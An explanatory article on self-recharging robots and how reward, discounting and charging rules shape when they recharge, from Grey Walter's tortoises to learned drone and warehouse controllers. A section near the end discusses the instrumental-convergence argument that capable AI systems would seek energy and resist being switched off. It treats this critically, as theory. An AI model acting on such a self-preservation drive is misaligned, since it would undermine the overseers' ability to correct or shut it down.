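# Self-recharging robots and the design of rewards for energy upkeep

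## Why a robot's battery raises a question about reward

A self-recharging robot is a battery-powered mobile robot that returns to an energy source without a person's help. The most familiar kind is the robot vacuum cleaner, which cleans until its battery runs low, drives to a dock and stays there until it has enough charge to continue. Engineers call the planning behind this the autonomous recharging problem. Kannan, Marmol and colleagues (2013), in *The Autonomous Recharging Problem*, describe it as working out when, where and how robots should recharge to operate as efficiently as possible.

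A robot vacuum cannot clean while it charges, but if it never charges, it stops for good when its battery runs out. Its design must therefore make it leave its work in time to recharge. Many robots learn their behaviour from a numerical score called reward. Their designers have to decide whether the reward should count only the work or the battery too, or whether a separate rule should govern charging.

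### Batteries, gauges and docks

A battery's *state of charge* is the energy left in it as a fraction of what it holds when full. It has to be inferred, typically from the battery's voltage or from a running total of the current that has flowed in and out, and the inference depends on the battery's chemistry, temperature and capacity. In *Towards Socially Constrained Power Management for Long-Term Operation of Mobile Robots*, Deshmukh, Vargas and colleagues (2010) review methods ranging from simple empirical fits to models of the whole system as an electrical circuit, and note that the circuit models gave the largest errors. Some robots instead use the time since the last charge, which is easier to build but less accurate. A robot that overestimates its charge can run out of power before it reaches the charger.

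Computing drains a robot's battery as well as driving, so the robot loses charge even when it computes while standing still. Deshmukh and colleagues cite measurements of the Pioneer 3DX, a wheeled research robot, in which motion took at most 44.6 percent of the power and the onboard computer took between a third and two thirds.

To recharge, the robot has to find the charger and make electrical contact with it, and the last few centimetres are the hard part. In the late 1990s Hada and Yuta used infrared sensors and a strip of reflective tape on the floor to guide a robot in. Another group adapted a method from aircraft landing, using a long-range infrared beacon to bring the robot close and a laser range finder to line it up with a patterned grid at the station. Silverman and colleagues used a dock that tolerated large errors of angle and position. Swapping the battery avoids the long wait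 at a charger. Deshmukh and colleagues describe a team of robots that exchange batteries, but the exchange requires high precision.

A robot that doesn't swap its battery has to wait a long time to recharge. In 2010 a Roomba vacuum took about three hours to charge and ran for about two, so it could clean for at most 40 percent of the day. The larger Pioneer P3AT took three to four hours to charge and ran for three to four hours.

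Most mobile robots have to alternate between charging and working, because energy takes time to transfer and the robot cannot work during that time. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) begin their analysis with this constraint in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*. One round of charging, travelling to work, working and travelling back is a *work-refuel cycle*. Some robots don't need to alternate. A factory arm draws on the mains as it welds, and a solar-powered robot can collect energy while it works.

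The robot that Wawerla and Vaughan simulated could work for just under a third of each cycle of charging, driving and working. Its battery held about 2.8 ampere-hours. The robot charged at 2 amperes, drew 2 amperes while driving and 4 while working, and needed about 85 seconds to get from the charger to the work site. A full charge from empty therefore took 84 minutes. The two trips took about 3 minutes and used a little of the charge, which left enough for about 41 minutes of work.

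Too much time at the charger can be as damaging as too little. In *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of their textbook on robots and intelligence, Pfeifer and Scheier (1999) describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. People keep leaving cans while it charges, so if it charges for too long, more cans pile up than it could clear even by working every minute it is off the charger. Pfeifer and Scheier call this an irrecoverable deficit and count a robot as self-sufficient only if it can avoid such deficits in both its work and its battery.

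### Reward, policy and discounting

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program uses reward to improve its behaviour. At each time step the robot is in some *state*, meaning everything about its situation that affects what happens next. For a vacuum, that would include its position, the dirt on the floor and its battery charge. The robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward or heading for the dock, which leads to a new state. A formula chosen by the designer then produces a number, the *reward*, which the robot can receive without enjoying anything. The rule that picks an action in each situation is the *policy*. The program learns by adjusting the policy over many trials so that the robot collects more reward in the long run.

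A *task reward* is given for work the robot's owner wants done, such as one point for each square metre cleaned. An *energy reward* depends on the battery or on charging, such as a point for reaching the dock or a penalty that grows as the charge falls.

Most formulations also make later reward count for less. They multiply reward by a *discount factor*, a number γ below 1, once for every step of delay, so that the quantity to maximize is

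r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. It is compound interest run backwards. Wawerla and Vaughan justify it by urgency: geologists can wait a day or two for observations from Mars, and trapped miners cannot wait that long for a rescue robot. In one of their simulations γ is 0.9997 per second, which looks like hardly any discount at all. But an hour has 3,600 seconds, and 0.9997 multiplied by itself 3,600 times is about 0.34. A piece of work that the robot does after an hour on the charger is worth a third of the same work done at once.

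Under discounting, every minute of charging lowers the value of later rewards by delaying them. But if the battery runs out away from the charger, the robot can earn no further reward. The battery can therefore affect which policy is best even when the reward formula doesn't include it, because the state of charge determines how much work the robot can still do. A learning robot may not find that policy.

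### Walter's tortoises

Robots were designed to recharge themselves well before anyone trained one by reward. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small three-wheeled machines at his house and showed them to the press in December 1949. He called them tortoises and named them Elmer and Elsie. Walter (1953) explained in *The Design of M. Speculatrix* that each had only two sensors, two amplifying elements that stood in for nerve cells, and two motors. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the front wheel, and with it a photocell, so the machine crept along in loops. Moderate light on the photocell stopped the steering, and the tortoise drove at full speed toward the light. Bright light started the steering again at half speed, and the tortoise swerved away.

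*The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) reconstructs Walter's plan for recharging from his papers. The plan relied on the way this circuit changed as the battery ran down. The amplifiers grew weaker, and a lamp that would have repelled a freshly charged tortoise no longer did. Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch. A well-charged tortoise would veer off at the entrance, but a depleted one would continue inside, where the charger would hold it still until the battery was full. The lamp would then repel it again. The falling charge changed the tortoise's steering by altering the circuit, without a gauge, a stored threshold or a reward.

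There is little evidence that the whole cycle ever worked. Viewers of a 1950 BBC newsreel heard that Elsie ran home to be charged when her batteries began to fail. Holland studied the film and concluded that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to get a straight run into the hutch. He found no record of a fully successful cycle. Walter conceded that, left alone, "a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside", out of energy. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch had a lamp but never a charger. Photographs show Elsie finding her way into the lit hutch, with a candle on her back to trace the path. They are good evidence that light attracted her, but they cannot establish that a low battery brought her in.

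*Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), an online history of the circuits, reports that the low-battery effect did not appear in a restored tortoise from 1951 or in working replicas, though it suggests that finer relay adjustment and the right room lighting might produce it. It also reprints K. H. Fletcher's rival explanation from 1951, that a weak battery fails to drive the steering motor, and says Fletcher may have seen the effect and guessed at the cause. Deshmukh and colleagues credit Walter with the first autonomous recharging of mobile robots without mentioning these doubts, but the surviving record makes it hard to credit him with more than the design.

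### Toda's fungus eater

Walter's tortoises had no job, so no useful work went undone while they charged in the hutch, and he never had to ask how much charging was worth. The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda built that question into a thought experiment published in 1962. A robot alone on a distant planet must collect uranium ore. It gets its energy from wild fungi, and if its store of fungus runs out, it stops permanently. Toda was interested in people, and he thought psychologists would learn more from a simple but complete creature that has to see, move, plan and feed itself than from ever narrower tests of memory or perception.

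In the first paper, *The Design of a Fungus-Eater*, and in the work that followed, the robot's only goal is to collect uranium. Toda and Miyamae (1967) stress in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game* that survival is not part of the goal. The robot gathers fungus only as far as this leads to more uranium, even if it may look like a glutton trying to stay alive. It would let itself run out of energy if that gave a larger total. They distinguish the end value of uranium from the means value of fungus, and complain that decision theory had somewhat neglected the difference.

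They then simplified the story until they could solve it. The robot moves along a chain of forks, and each step uses one unit of the energy it gets from fungus. With probability *p*, a fork has uranium on one path and a fungus on the other; otherwise both paths are empty. A fungus holds *a* units of energy. If only starvation can end the robot's life, the best policy depends only on the product *pa*. When *pa* is below 1, the robot should always take the uranium and ignore the fungus, even though it will starve sooner.

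The reason is a matter of exchange rates. Suppose a fungus holds 3 units and *p* is 0.3. To eat one, the robot gives up one piece of uranium. In return it gets 3 more steps, each with a 0.3 chance of offering uranium, so the meal buys 0.9 of a piece on average. That is a bad trade. A robot that starts with 15 units should spend them all on mining and expect 4.5 pieces. Raise *p* to 0.5 and the same meal buys 1.5 pieces, so eating pays. With a fixed date on which the robot must stop anyway, it should first gather enough fungus to last until about that date and then mine without interruption. (With no such date the mathematics turns absurd: the robot should gather an infinite stock of fungus before it mines anything.)

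In a more complex version, fungus and uranium can also turn up separately, and the robot's life has a fixed length. The solution is then a curve that gives a critical fungus supply for each amount of remaining life. The robot should choose fungus if its supply is below that level and uranium if it is above. In reinforcement learning, this rule is called a policy, and the critical supply closely resembles a *recharge threshold*, the state of charge at which a robot stops working and goes to the charger.

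Toda and Miyamae also had nearly 200 students at Hokkaido University play the simple game, with 15 units to start and 3 units in each fungus. When *p* was 0.5, the students' preference for fungus dropped sharply once their supply rose above roughly 5 units, as if many had set themselves a threshold. This was not the optimal policy for an endless game, but the students knew that the experiment would end. Toda and Miyamae worked out that if the game has a constant chance of ending at each step, a constant threshold is the best policy, provided that fungus is plentiful enough to be worth eating. The chance of surviving each step acts as a discount factor in the calculation.

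When *p* was 0.3, the students should have ignored fungus, but they kept eating it. Toda and Miyamae attributed this to boredom, since a player who mined and starved had to sit and watch the others. If they were right, the students placed a value on staying in the game that was not in the rules. A robot's designer can add such a value deliberately.

### Three ways to provide for energy

One option is to reward only the task. The designer of a robot vacuum would reward it for the floor it cleans and leave the battery out of the formula, so charging would be worthwhile only for the cleaning it makes possible later. Wawerla and Vaughan take this approach. The goal for both their robot and its owner is to get the most reward from work, and they describe both as "indifferent" to how long the robot lasts.

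Another option is to reward energy too. The score becomes the task reward plus *w* times an energy reward, where the weight *w* sets how much charge matters relative to cleaning. Wawerla and Vaughan contrast their approach with Birk's. In the 1990s, Birk's robots learned to choose between recharging and fighting off competitors, with survivability as the measure of value. The Cyber Rodents, Japanese robots that learned to capture battery packs, are another example of rewarding energy.

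The designer can also keep the robot charged with a rule outside the reward. Many commercial robots return to the charger when the battery falls below a fixed level, whatever they are doing. More generally, the designer can impose an *energy constraint*, such as "never run flat away from the dock", and let the robot maximize its task reward using only policies that satisfy it.

These designs can be impossible to tell apart by watching the robot. A vacuum that returns to its dock with 20 percent of its charge left might do so because docking now lets it clean more floor tomorrow, because docking itself earns reward, or because it is programmed to return at that level. Pfeifer and Scheier warn against inferring an internal mechanism from behaviour. The designs behave differently in unusual situations. Suppose the vacuum has just enough charge either to finish the last room or to return to its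 dock, and its owner will never need it again. If it is rewarded only for cleaning, the best policy is to finish the room. A strict rule against running flat sends it back to the dock. If the reward also includes an energy term, the best policy depends on *w*.

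## Robots that learned to recharge without being rewarded for it

A robot can learn to recharge itself even if it is scored only on its work. Floreano and Mondada (1996), in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, scored a small robot for driving fast and avoiding walls, but not for charging. After ten days of automated trial and selection, the robot drove to a charger seconds before its battery ran out and left immediately after charging.

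### A score for driving fast

The robot, a Khepera, was a disc 55 millimetres across that weighed 70 grams. Floreano and Mondada placed it in a walled arena of 40 by 45 centimetres at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. A tower of small lamps stood in one corner and gave the only light in the room. Under the tower, a patch of black floor with a radius of about 8 centimetres served as the charger. Infrared sensors around the robot's body detected walls within 4 or 5 centimetres. Two sensors also measured the surrounding light, and one underneath distinguished black floor from grey.

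The battery was simulated in software. A full charge lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and touching the black floor refilled it instantly. The motors drew their power through a cable. The Khepera also had a real battery, but it ran for about 40 minutes and took another 30 to charge. Floreano and Mondada estimated that the experiment would have taken around six years with the real battery.

A small neural network turned the sensor readings into wheel speeds. It had 12 inputs, one of them for the battery level, and five intermediate (hidden) units, which also received their own activity from the previous step. A list of 102 numbers determined how the network responded. Floreano and Mondada began with 100 random lists and let each one drive the robot for a single "life". The program made more copies of the higher-scoring lists for the next generation, then swapped parts between some of the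 copies and changed some numbers at random. The network didn't learn during a life, so all improvement came from selection between lives.

Researchers call the score in such a procedure *fitness*. At every step the robot earned

Φ = V(1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot speeding across open floor earned close to 1, and a robot standing still or pressed against a wall earned close to 0. An earlier version of the formula had also rewarded driving straight. Floreano and Mondada dropped that part, so a robot could do reasonably well by spinning on the spot in the middle of the arena. On the black floor it earned nothing at all.

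### Why charging paid anyway

A life ended when the battery ran out, or after 150 steps if the robot kept recharging. Suppose a robot earns 0.6 points per step on open floor. If it never charges, it drives for 50 steps and collects 30 points. If it reaches the charger each time with 5 steps of charge left and spends 3 steps there, it makes three visits, earns nothing for those 9 steps, and collects about 85 points over 150 steps. A robot that stays on the charger also lives for 150 steps but collects no points.

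Floreano and Mondada divided each total by 150, the maximum number of steps a robot could live. In the example, the robot that charges scores 0.56 and the one that doesn't scores 0.2. If they had divided by the number of steps each robot lived, the robot that never charged would have scored slightly higher, at 0.6. The incentive to charge came from summing the score over a life whose length depended on the battery.

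Toda's fungus eater faced the same kind of trade-off between eating and mining. The Khepera's trade-off favored recharging, because a visit to the charger took a few steps of driving and gave the robot enough energy for about 45 more.

### What the robot did as its charge fell

Over 240 generations the best robots lived increasingly long, and in the last 90 they also spent less time on the charger. Floreano and Mondada then examined the best network of the final generation. It drove the robot at nearly full speed and turned it sharply at the walls. The robot returned to the charger only when about 10 percent of its charge remained, enough for about 5 more steps. It stayed there just long enough to turn round.

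A robot on a fixed circuit that happened to cross the black patch might look much the same. To rule this out, Floreano and Mondada started the robot from four places equally far from the charger, once with a full battery and once with 12 percent. It avoided the charger when the battery was full and drove straight there when it was low, so the battery reading must have changed its route. Walter's photographs of his tortoise Elsie can't be compared in this way.

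When Floreano and Mondada switched off the lamps, the robot drove about much as usual at first, then circled in the middle of the arena for its last 18 steps. They concluded that the robot starts to return when about a third of its charge is left, and that it steers by the light.

One hidden unit seemed to control the robot's return to the charger. Its activity stayed low while the robot drove around, then climbed from when the battery reached a critical level until the robot reached the charger. In a separate test, Floreano and Mondada held the feedback between the hidden units constant and recorded this unit's response at regularly spaced positions. The responses formed a rough map of the arena, which changed with the direction the robot faced but hardly at all with the battery level. Neither test alone showed that the unit tracked both battery and place. Floreano and Mondada compared the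 unit with cells in a rat's hippocampus that respond to location, but said the similarity was only functional.

The robot missed the charger from a few starting points, usually by millimetres and never by more than 3 centimetres. A repeat run with different random numbers did about as well after only 150 generations. Robots never learned to reach the charger regularly when the arena had small round obstacles from the beginning. Floreano and Mondada then added the obstacles only after the robots had learned to find the charger. That run lasted almost 1,000 hours, and even its best robots reached the charger from only a few starting points.

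### What the designers supplied

Floreano and Mondada describe finding the charger and returning in time as sub-goals that the robot created for itself. The fitness formula includes neither, but their other design choices made both easy to evolve. The network already received the battery level as an input, so selection only had to give that input an effect. A lamp marked the charger. The black patch covered nearly 3 percent of a very small arena, so a robot driving around would cross it by chance now and then. Because the refill was instant, each chance crossing gave the robot up to 50 extra steps. If the robot had needed to stand still for 30 steps to recharge, driving across the patch would have gained it almost nothing.

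Later tests revealed how narrow the learned behaviour was. Floreano, in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, disabled the refill, and the robot stayed on the black patch, moving over it until its energy ran out. When he moved the lamps to another corner and left the charger where it was, the robot drove to the lamps and ran flat there. The network had learned to follow a landmark that had always stood beside the charger. (Floreano also gives the charge left on arrival as about 2 percent, a single step's worth, where the original paper has about 10.)

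Further selection quickly corrected the mistake. Floreano moved the lamps to each of the other three corners in turn and restarted the evolution from the final generation. Within 20 generations, less than a tenth of the original training time, the best robots did as well as before. He suggests that the population still contained enough variety to adapt, including networks that had done poorly in the original arena but suited the new one better.

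In some conditions a robot can recharge regularly while hardly using its battery reading. Seth (1998), in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, repeated the experiment in simulation. In some runs he added large random errors to the simulated sensors and movements and varied the arena between trials. In others he added almost no errors. Both kinds of run eventually produced robots with equally high fitness but different behavior. Robots from the noisy runs circled when the light was off, like the original Khepera. Those from the quiet runs drove straight and turned at walls, which took them over the charger often enough, and removing the light made no clear difference to them. Without walls, the quiet-run robot that Seth tested reached the charger only once in a series of trials. Only the noisy-run networks also worked on real Kheperas.

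Seth's result means a long life and regular charging are weak evidence that a robot responds to its battery level. Floreano and Mondada's comparison of full and low batteries from the same starting points is much better evidence, because a robot following a fixed route would move the same way with either battery level.

### Drones that must land to charge

More recent learned controllers handle longer tasks and slower chargers. In *Learning to Recharge*, Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drones to inspect an area too large for one flight. They used deep reinforcement learning, with a large neural network as the policy. The drone moves over a grid of up to 50 by 50 cells and must see every target cell and then land. A full battery lasts 100 steps and takes 50 steps to recharge.

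The drones received a reward of 0.01 for each newly covered cell and a penalty of 0.02 for every step, including steps spent charging. Charging itself earned no reward. On the three maps used in training, the drones completed nearly all their test missions. They took about 18 percent fewer steps than a simple program that flew to the nearest uncovered cell it could reach and landed for a full charge when no uncovered cell was within reach. On an unfamiliar map with a long barrier across the middle, the drones completed only about a quarter of the missions.

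The drones learned only part of this from the task reward. The program blocked any move that would have left too little charge to reach a landing zone, so a drone could never run out of power in the air. The policy still determined whether a drone returned before it had to, where it landed and how long it charged.

Theile and colleagues also trained drones without this protection. Running out of battery in the air, or breaking another rule of the simulation, ended the mission and lost the drone 5 points. With nothing blocked, two of the three policies never took off. The third covered as much as it could on one charge and did not come back. In a milder version, the program blocked impossible actions and entry into no-fly zones but let the drones run out of battery. These drones learned to recharge, though more slowly, and after 120 million steps they still crashed in 5 to 10 percent of missions.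 They are the closest match to the Khepera, but the penalty for running out of battery is already a small energy reward.

Whether that penalty was large enough depended on the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, losing 0.02 points at every step adds up to at most 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2 points, so a crash that loses 5 points is worse than flying on without finishing the mission. At 0.999, the step losses can add up to 20 points, and a drone that hasn't yet learned to finish its mission does better to crash early. Theile and colleagues saw this happen when they raised the discount factor during training. Drones that the program kept from running out of charge did benefit from the increase. They learned the task early at 0.99 and later learned to finish it in fewer steps.

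### Energy as a means to almost any goal

The Khepera experiment resembles an argument about much more capable machines. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, argues that a sufficiently powerful system with almost any goal will try to acquire space, time, matter and usable energy, because more of these helps it achieve more of the goal. It argues that such a system will also protect itself. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess, which should try to avoid being turned off if that would mean playing no chess. Philosophers now call this kind of argument instrumental convergence. Omohundro applies it to goal-seeking systems of any design, including those built with genetic algorithms, the kind of method Floreano and Mondada used.

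The Khepera is a physical example of the first step in this argument. Its fitness formula left out energy, but the robot could not keep driving without it, and selection produced a robot that recharged itself. A network of 102 numbers was enough, without any reasoning about the future, because selection had already discarded the lists of numbers that drove the robot until it ran out of energy.

The experiment is much weaker evidence for the rest. The Khepera recharged only at the last moment and avoided the charger when its battery was full. Its battery had a fixed size and it earned no reward for time on the charger, so it had nothing to gain from accumulating more energy. *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) describes drives both to acquire resources and to use them efficiently, and the Khepera's sparing visits fit the efficiency drive far better. The robot also had no way to resist being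 switched off, because the program ended every life at 150 steps regardless of what the robot did.

A system with a reason to secure energy may still have little worth securing, or may never learn to secure it. When fungus was scarce or poor, the best policy for Toda's fungus eater was to ignore it and mine until it starved. The drones that never took off could have earned far more by flying and recharging, but they didn't learn to do so in training. Omohundro's argument applies to systems powerful enough to work out what serves their goals, and neither the Khepera nor the drones could do that.

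### Why designers still reward energy

Even when charging would increase a robot's total task reward, it can be hard to learn from that reward alone, because the battery runs out long after the decision that caused it. For example, a robot vacuum with 100 steps of charge might clean its way steadily out from its dock. At step 50 it passes the last point from which it can return, but it keeps collecting reward for clean floor until the battery dies 50 steps later. A learning program has to trace the failure back to the move at step 50, which looked as good as any other. Before it can learn the alternative, it also has to try turning back, charging and setting out again, none of which earns any reward at the time.

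The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists such delays among the difficulties specific to reinforcement learning, and compares them to chess, where the result comes only at the end. Floreano and Mondada avoided the difficulty by using selection, which compares the totals of whole lives and doesn't need to trace a loss to a particular step. Their method took 24,000 lives, even for a very small network in a very small arena.

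*Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions* (Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer, 2025) directly compared faster and slower signals in a simulation of 40 warehouse transport robots that shared three charging stations. After each job, a learned policy decided whether the robot should charge and to what level, although charging was compulsory at 20 percent or below. The main aim was to shorten the average time from an order's arrival to its completion.

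Rewarding robots for a low average time per order produced by far the worst policy, with an average of 4,898 seconds. A reward based on the number of orders waiting cut this to 675 seconds, slightly better than the 702 seconds of the best hand-written charging rule. Both rewards measure only work, but the average over all completed orders barely changes after one charging decision, while the queue starts to grow soon after too many robots have gone to charge. Bischoff and colleagues raise the same general problem, that delay makes it hard to identify which action led to an outcome. They reached 589 seconds by combining the two rewards with a bonus for keeping robots free while orders waited.

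They also tried rewarding and penalizing the charging decisions directly. With an extra rule that interrupted charging when orders were waiting and no robot was free, this policy averaged 582 seconds, the same as the policy with the combined reward. Without the rule, its average rose to 720 seconds. The clearer benefit was in training, which was the most stable of all the versions. The policy trained on completion time began to deteriorate after about 200,000 steps and never recovered. The reward may not fully explain that stability, because this version also gave the policy only two choices, a full charge or none.

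An energy reward can also penalize a robot as soon as it goes too far to reach a charger. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy-Aware Coverage Path Planning for Precision Agriculture*, simulated a farm robot that had to visit every open cell of a field. The robot gained points for covering new ground and lost points for using energy. It also gained 0.5 points at each step while it could still reach a charger and lost 3 points when it couldn't. For the vacuum in the example, such a penalty would arrive at step 51 instead of step 100. On the simplest map, raising the weight on the charger-related part of the reward from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the average number of energy violations during training from 73 to 32. Coverage rose slightly, from 94.9 to 96.6 percent.

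## How much recharging the task itself justifies

A bonus for charging may make a robot easier to train, but it can also keep the robot at the charger when it should be working. To tell whether it does, a designer needs to know how much charging the work alone would justify. Wawerla and Vaughan calculated this for a robot with one charger and one work site. They found that the robot should sometimes stop charging long before its battery is full, and that for very urgent work it should never return to charge.

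### The model

In each work-refuel cycle, the robot earns one point for every second of work, discounted from the start by a factor β per second (γ in the earlier formula). Charging and driving earn nothing, and if the battery runs out away from the charger, the robot earns nothing more.

Let C be the rate at which the robot gains charge at the charger, D and W the rates at which it uses charge while driving and working, and τ the time for a one-way trip. The worked example is the robot described earlier, with C = 2, D = 2 and W = 4 amperes, τ = 85 seconds and a battery of 10,080 ampere-seconds (2.8 ampere-hours). Suppose the robot starts empty, charges for *t* seconds and later works for *s* seconds. Its charge has to cover the work and both trips:

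Ct = Ws + 2Dτ

With the numbers above, s = t/2 − 85. The first 170 seconds of charging provide only enough energy for the driving, and each second after that adds half a second of work.

Work begins at time t + τ, so one session earns

R₀ = β^(t+τ) × (1 − β^s) / (−ln β)

The first factor discounts the work for the delay before it starts. The rest is the value of *s* seconds of work, with each second worth slightly less than the one before.

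### When to stop working

Wawerla and Vaughan show that only two recharge thresholds make sense. The robot can leave work with just enough charge to get home (Dτ), or work until the battery is flat. If it left before reaching Dτ, it would carry unused charge back to the charger and delay work it could have done at once, and if it tried to get home after that point, it would run out on the way and waste the charge it used driving.

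In the example, the trip home takes 170 ampere-seconds, so a robot that is going to return should leave work with 1.7 percent of its charge left. This threshold is much lower than most real robots use, because the model includes no uncertainty.

### How long to charge

If the robot has only one job to do, charging for one more second delays the whole session by a second and adds C/W seconds of work at the end. The delay lowers the reward in proportion to 1 − β^s. The extra work raises it in proportion to (C/W)β^s. The robot should charge until these are equal, which happens when

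β^s = 1 / (1 + C/W)

Here C/W is one half, so the right-hand side is two thirds. The robot should take on enough charge to work until a second of work is worth two thirds of what it was worth when the session began. At β = 0.9997 per second, the value falls to this level after 1,351 seconds of work. The length of the trip doesn't affect this figure, but a longer trip requires more charging. The best charging time is 2 × (1,351 + 85), or about 2,873 seconds, and the robot should leave the charger at 57 percent of capacity. When Wawerla and Vaughan tried different charging times in a robot simulator, the robot earned the most with 2,880 seconds.

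Their paper illustrates the formula with a much steeper discount, β = 0.97, and gives a best charging time of 86.6 seconds for an 85-second trip. That can't be right, because the two trips alone need 170 seconds of charging. The formula gives about 197 seconds for an 85-second trip, and 86.6 for a 30-second one. Wawerla's doctoral thesis, *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (2010), replaces the example with one in which the robot charges twice as fast, and its answer of 107.8 seconds agrees with the formula.

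If the robot keeps returning to work, each charging time affects every later session as well. A whole cycle lasts L = t + 2τ + s seconds, and each session is worth β^L times the one before it, so the total is

R₀ (1 + β^L + β^2L + …) = R₀ / (1 − β^L)

Wawerla and Vaughan found no formula for the best *t*, but a computer can try every value because the robot's battery gauge distinguishes fewer than 3,000 levels. The best charging time is 1,219 seconds, after which the robot leaves with its battery at only 24 percent of capacity. In simulated trials of almost 14 hours, the best time was 1,170 seconds, about 4 percent lower. Wawerla and Vaughan attribute the difference to trips that varied by up to 6 seconds and to the small reserve they had to add so that the robot would not run out of power on the way home.

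The robot charges for less time in repeated cycles than for a single job, where longer charging is the only way to get more work done. Because it can return to the charger between work periods, it does better to start work sooner and make the trip more often. It spends about 20 minutes charging and 9 minutes working in each 32-minute cycle.

If the robot charged to full every time, it would work 32 percent of the day instead of 27. But the work would come later, so by the formula above the robot would earn about 413 points in total instead of 751. An energy reward that kept this robot on the charger until its battery was full would therefore reduce the discounted value of its work by 45 percent.

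That loss depends entirely on the discount. At β = 0.9997, work delayed by a little under 40 minutes loses half its value, and a full charge takes 84 minutes. With no discount, the robot should charge fully, because a longer session spreads the fixed overhead of the two trips over more work.

### Working until the battery is flat

A robot that never returns to its charger can use the charge for the return trip to do more work. In the example, this gives it another 42.5 seconds of work, but it gives up every later session. At β = 0.9997, the extra work adds about 7 percent to the reward from the first session, far less than the roughly 129 percent that the later sessions would have added.

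The balance changes as work becomes more urgent. Below a discount factor of about 0.9979, the robot earns most by working until it is flat. At that value, work loses half its worth every five and a half minutes. If the robot charges for 556 seconds, the best time for a single job at this discount, the charge saved for the trip home would add about 17 percent to the reward from the session. All later cycles together would add about the same. (A charge of about 465 seconds is slightly better under either policy. It raises both figures to between 23 and 24 percent and leaves the crossover where it was.)

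Wawerla and Vaughan ran both policies in the simulator at discount factors from 0.985 to 0.9999, and the better policy changed near the predicted discount factor. The robot needs to compare the policies only once because exponential discounting shrinks all later rewards by the same proportion as time passes. If going home is worthwhile after the first session, it is worthwhile after every session. This would not hold for every kind of discounting. Wawerla notes that people and animals in experiments tend to discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward by a quantity that grows in proportion to the delay, and their preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer.

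Distance to the charger matters as much as urgency. If the trip took ten times as long, about 14 minutes, the crossover would rise to about 0.9998, and the robot in the example should work until its battery is flat, even at its original discount factor. Wawerla and Vaughan give the extreme case of the Viking lander, which carried a nuclear power source to Mars because returning to Earth for fresh batteries would have been impractical.

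Biologists have studied a similar choice between breeding once and dying, as Pacific salmon do, and breeding repeatedly, as most mammals do. Wawerla recounts Cole's 1954 calculation that an annual species would gain no more by becoming perennial than by adding one offspring to its average litter. This suggested that repeated breeding had surprisingly little benefit, until Charnov and Schaffer pointed out in 1973 that Cole had given adults and young the same chance of survival. Adults usually survive far better, which makes it worth keeping them alive to breed again. How much a robot should recharge also depends on what its survival is worth compared with one larger effort now.

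### What the robot itself is worth

In the model, the robot has no value apart from its work, which matches Wawerla and Vaughan's view that an owner is indifferent to how long the robot lasts. They call this a key difference between robots and animals. That is reasonable as a statement about purpose, since a robot that survives by never leaving its charger is useless. But the model leaves out what owners pay for their robots.

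Including even a small price for a replacement robot changes the result. For the robot in the example, the advantage of working until its battery is flat is greatest at a discount factor of about 0.996, where work loses half its value every three minutes. The robot then earns about 18.7 points by working until flat and 14.5 by returning to charge. One point is the value of a second of work done at the start, so the most the owner can gain by sacrificing the robot is the value of about four seconds of immediate work. The price of a replacement doesn't halve every three minutes, so it should count almost in full against that gain. Four seconds might be worth it for a robot digging toward trapped miners, but it is hard to think of an ordinary job where they would be.

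The discount factor also serves too many purposes. Wawerla gives several reasons for discounting: it makes the robot work promptly, reflects the owner's need to recover an investment, makes it possible to compare endless streams of reward, and accounts for the robot's eventual breakdown. These purposes require very different rates. A rescue may lose half its value in minutes, but the robot's next rescue, a month later, will matter just as much when it comes. A discount factor chosen for the urgency of one rescue makes the next one worth practically nothing, so the best choice under that calculation will be to sacrifice a robot the owner will need again.

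If a robot is easy to recover, working until its battery is flat can make sense for much less urgent jobs than in the model. The model treats a robot with a flat battery as permanently lost. That is accurate on a distant planet, where recovery is impossible, but someone can carry a robot vacuum cleaner back to its dock. Its owner loses a minute or two, not all the cleaning it would have done afterwards.

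Uncertainty justifies a larger reserve. The model's recharge threshold of 1.7 percent would strand the robot if its gauge read 2 percent too high or if a closed door doubled the trip. Bischoff and colleagues made charging compulsory at 20 percent to keep their warehouse robots from getting stranded. Much of the gap between 1.7 and 20 percent is a safety margin, and the margin a robot needs depends on how well it can predict its trips and measure its charge.

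Batteries also wear out. Wawerla and Vaughan's model leaves out this wear, as does the simulation by Bischoff and colleagues. *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) includes it when scheduling a whole fleet, weighing the wear from both charging and standing idle against late jobs. An owner who uses such a schedule cares how long the equipment lasts, because replacing it reduces the profit from the work. The robot doesn't need to value its own survival for this, since the owner can count the price of the robot, the cost of fetching it and the wear on its battery as ordinary costs.

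### Fixed thresholds, adaptive thresholds and rate maximizing

Many robots work in more than one place, so the best time to charge depends on where they are. In 2007, Wawerla and Vaughan published experiments, later included in Wawerla's thesis, on a simulated robot that visits a long list of sites in a given order. They based the task on a robotic boat that surveys plankton. The robot can recharge at one station or, usually more slowly, from solar panels wherever it stops. It therefore never gets stranded, and a bad charging decision only loses it time.

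They compared three rules with the best possible plan, which they found by searching every combination of charging stops:

- With a *fixed threshold*, the robot visits the charger whenever its charge falls below a set level. They set the level at the charge it would need to reach the charger from the farthest site.
- With an *adaptive threshold*, the robot checks before each leg whether it could reach the next site and then the charger. If it couldn't, it charges first.
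- The *rate maximizer* compares the opportunities to charge that lie ahead, and charges now if none of them is better.

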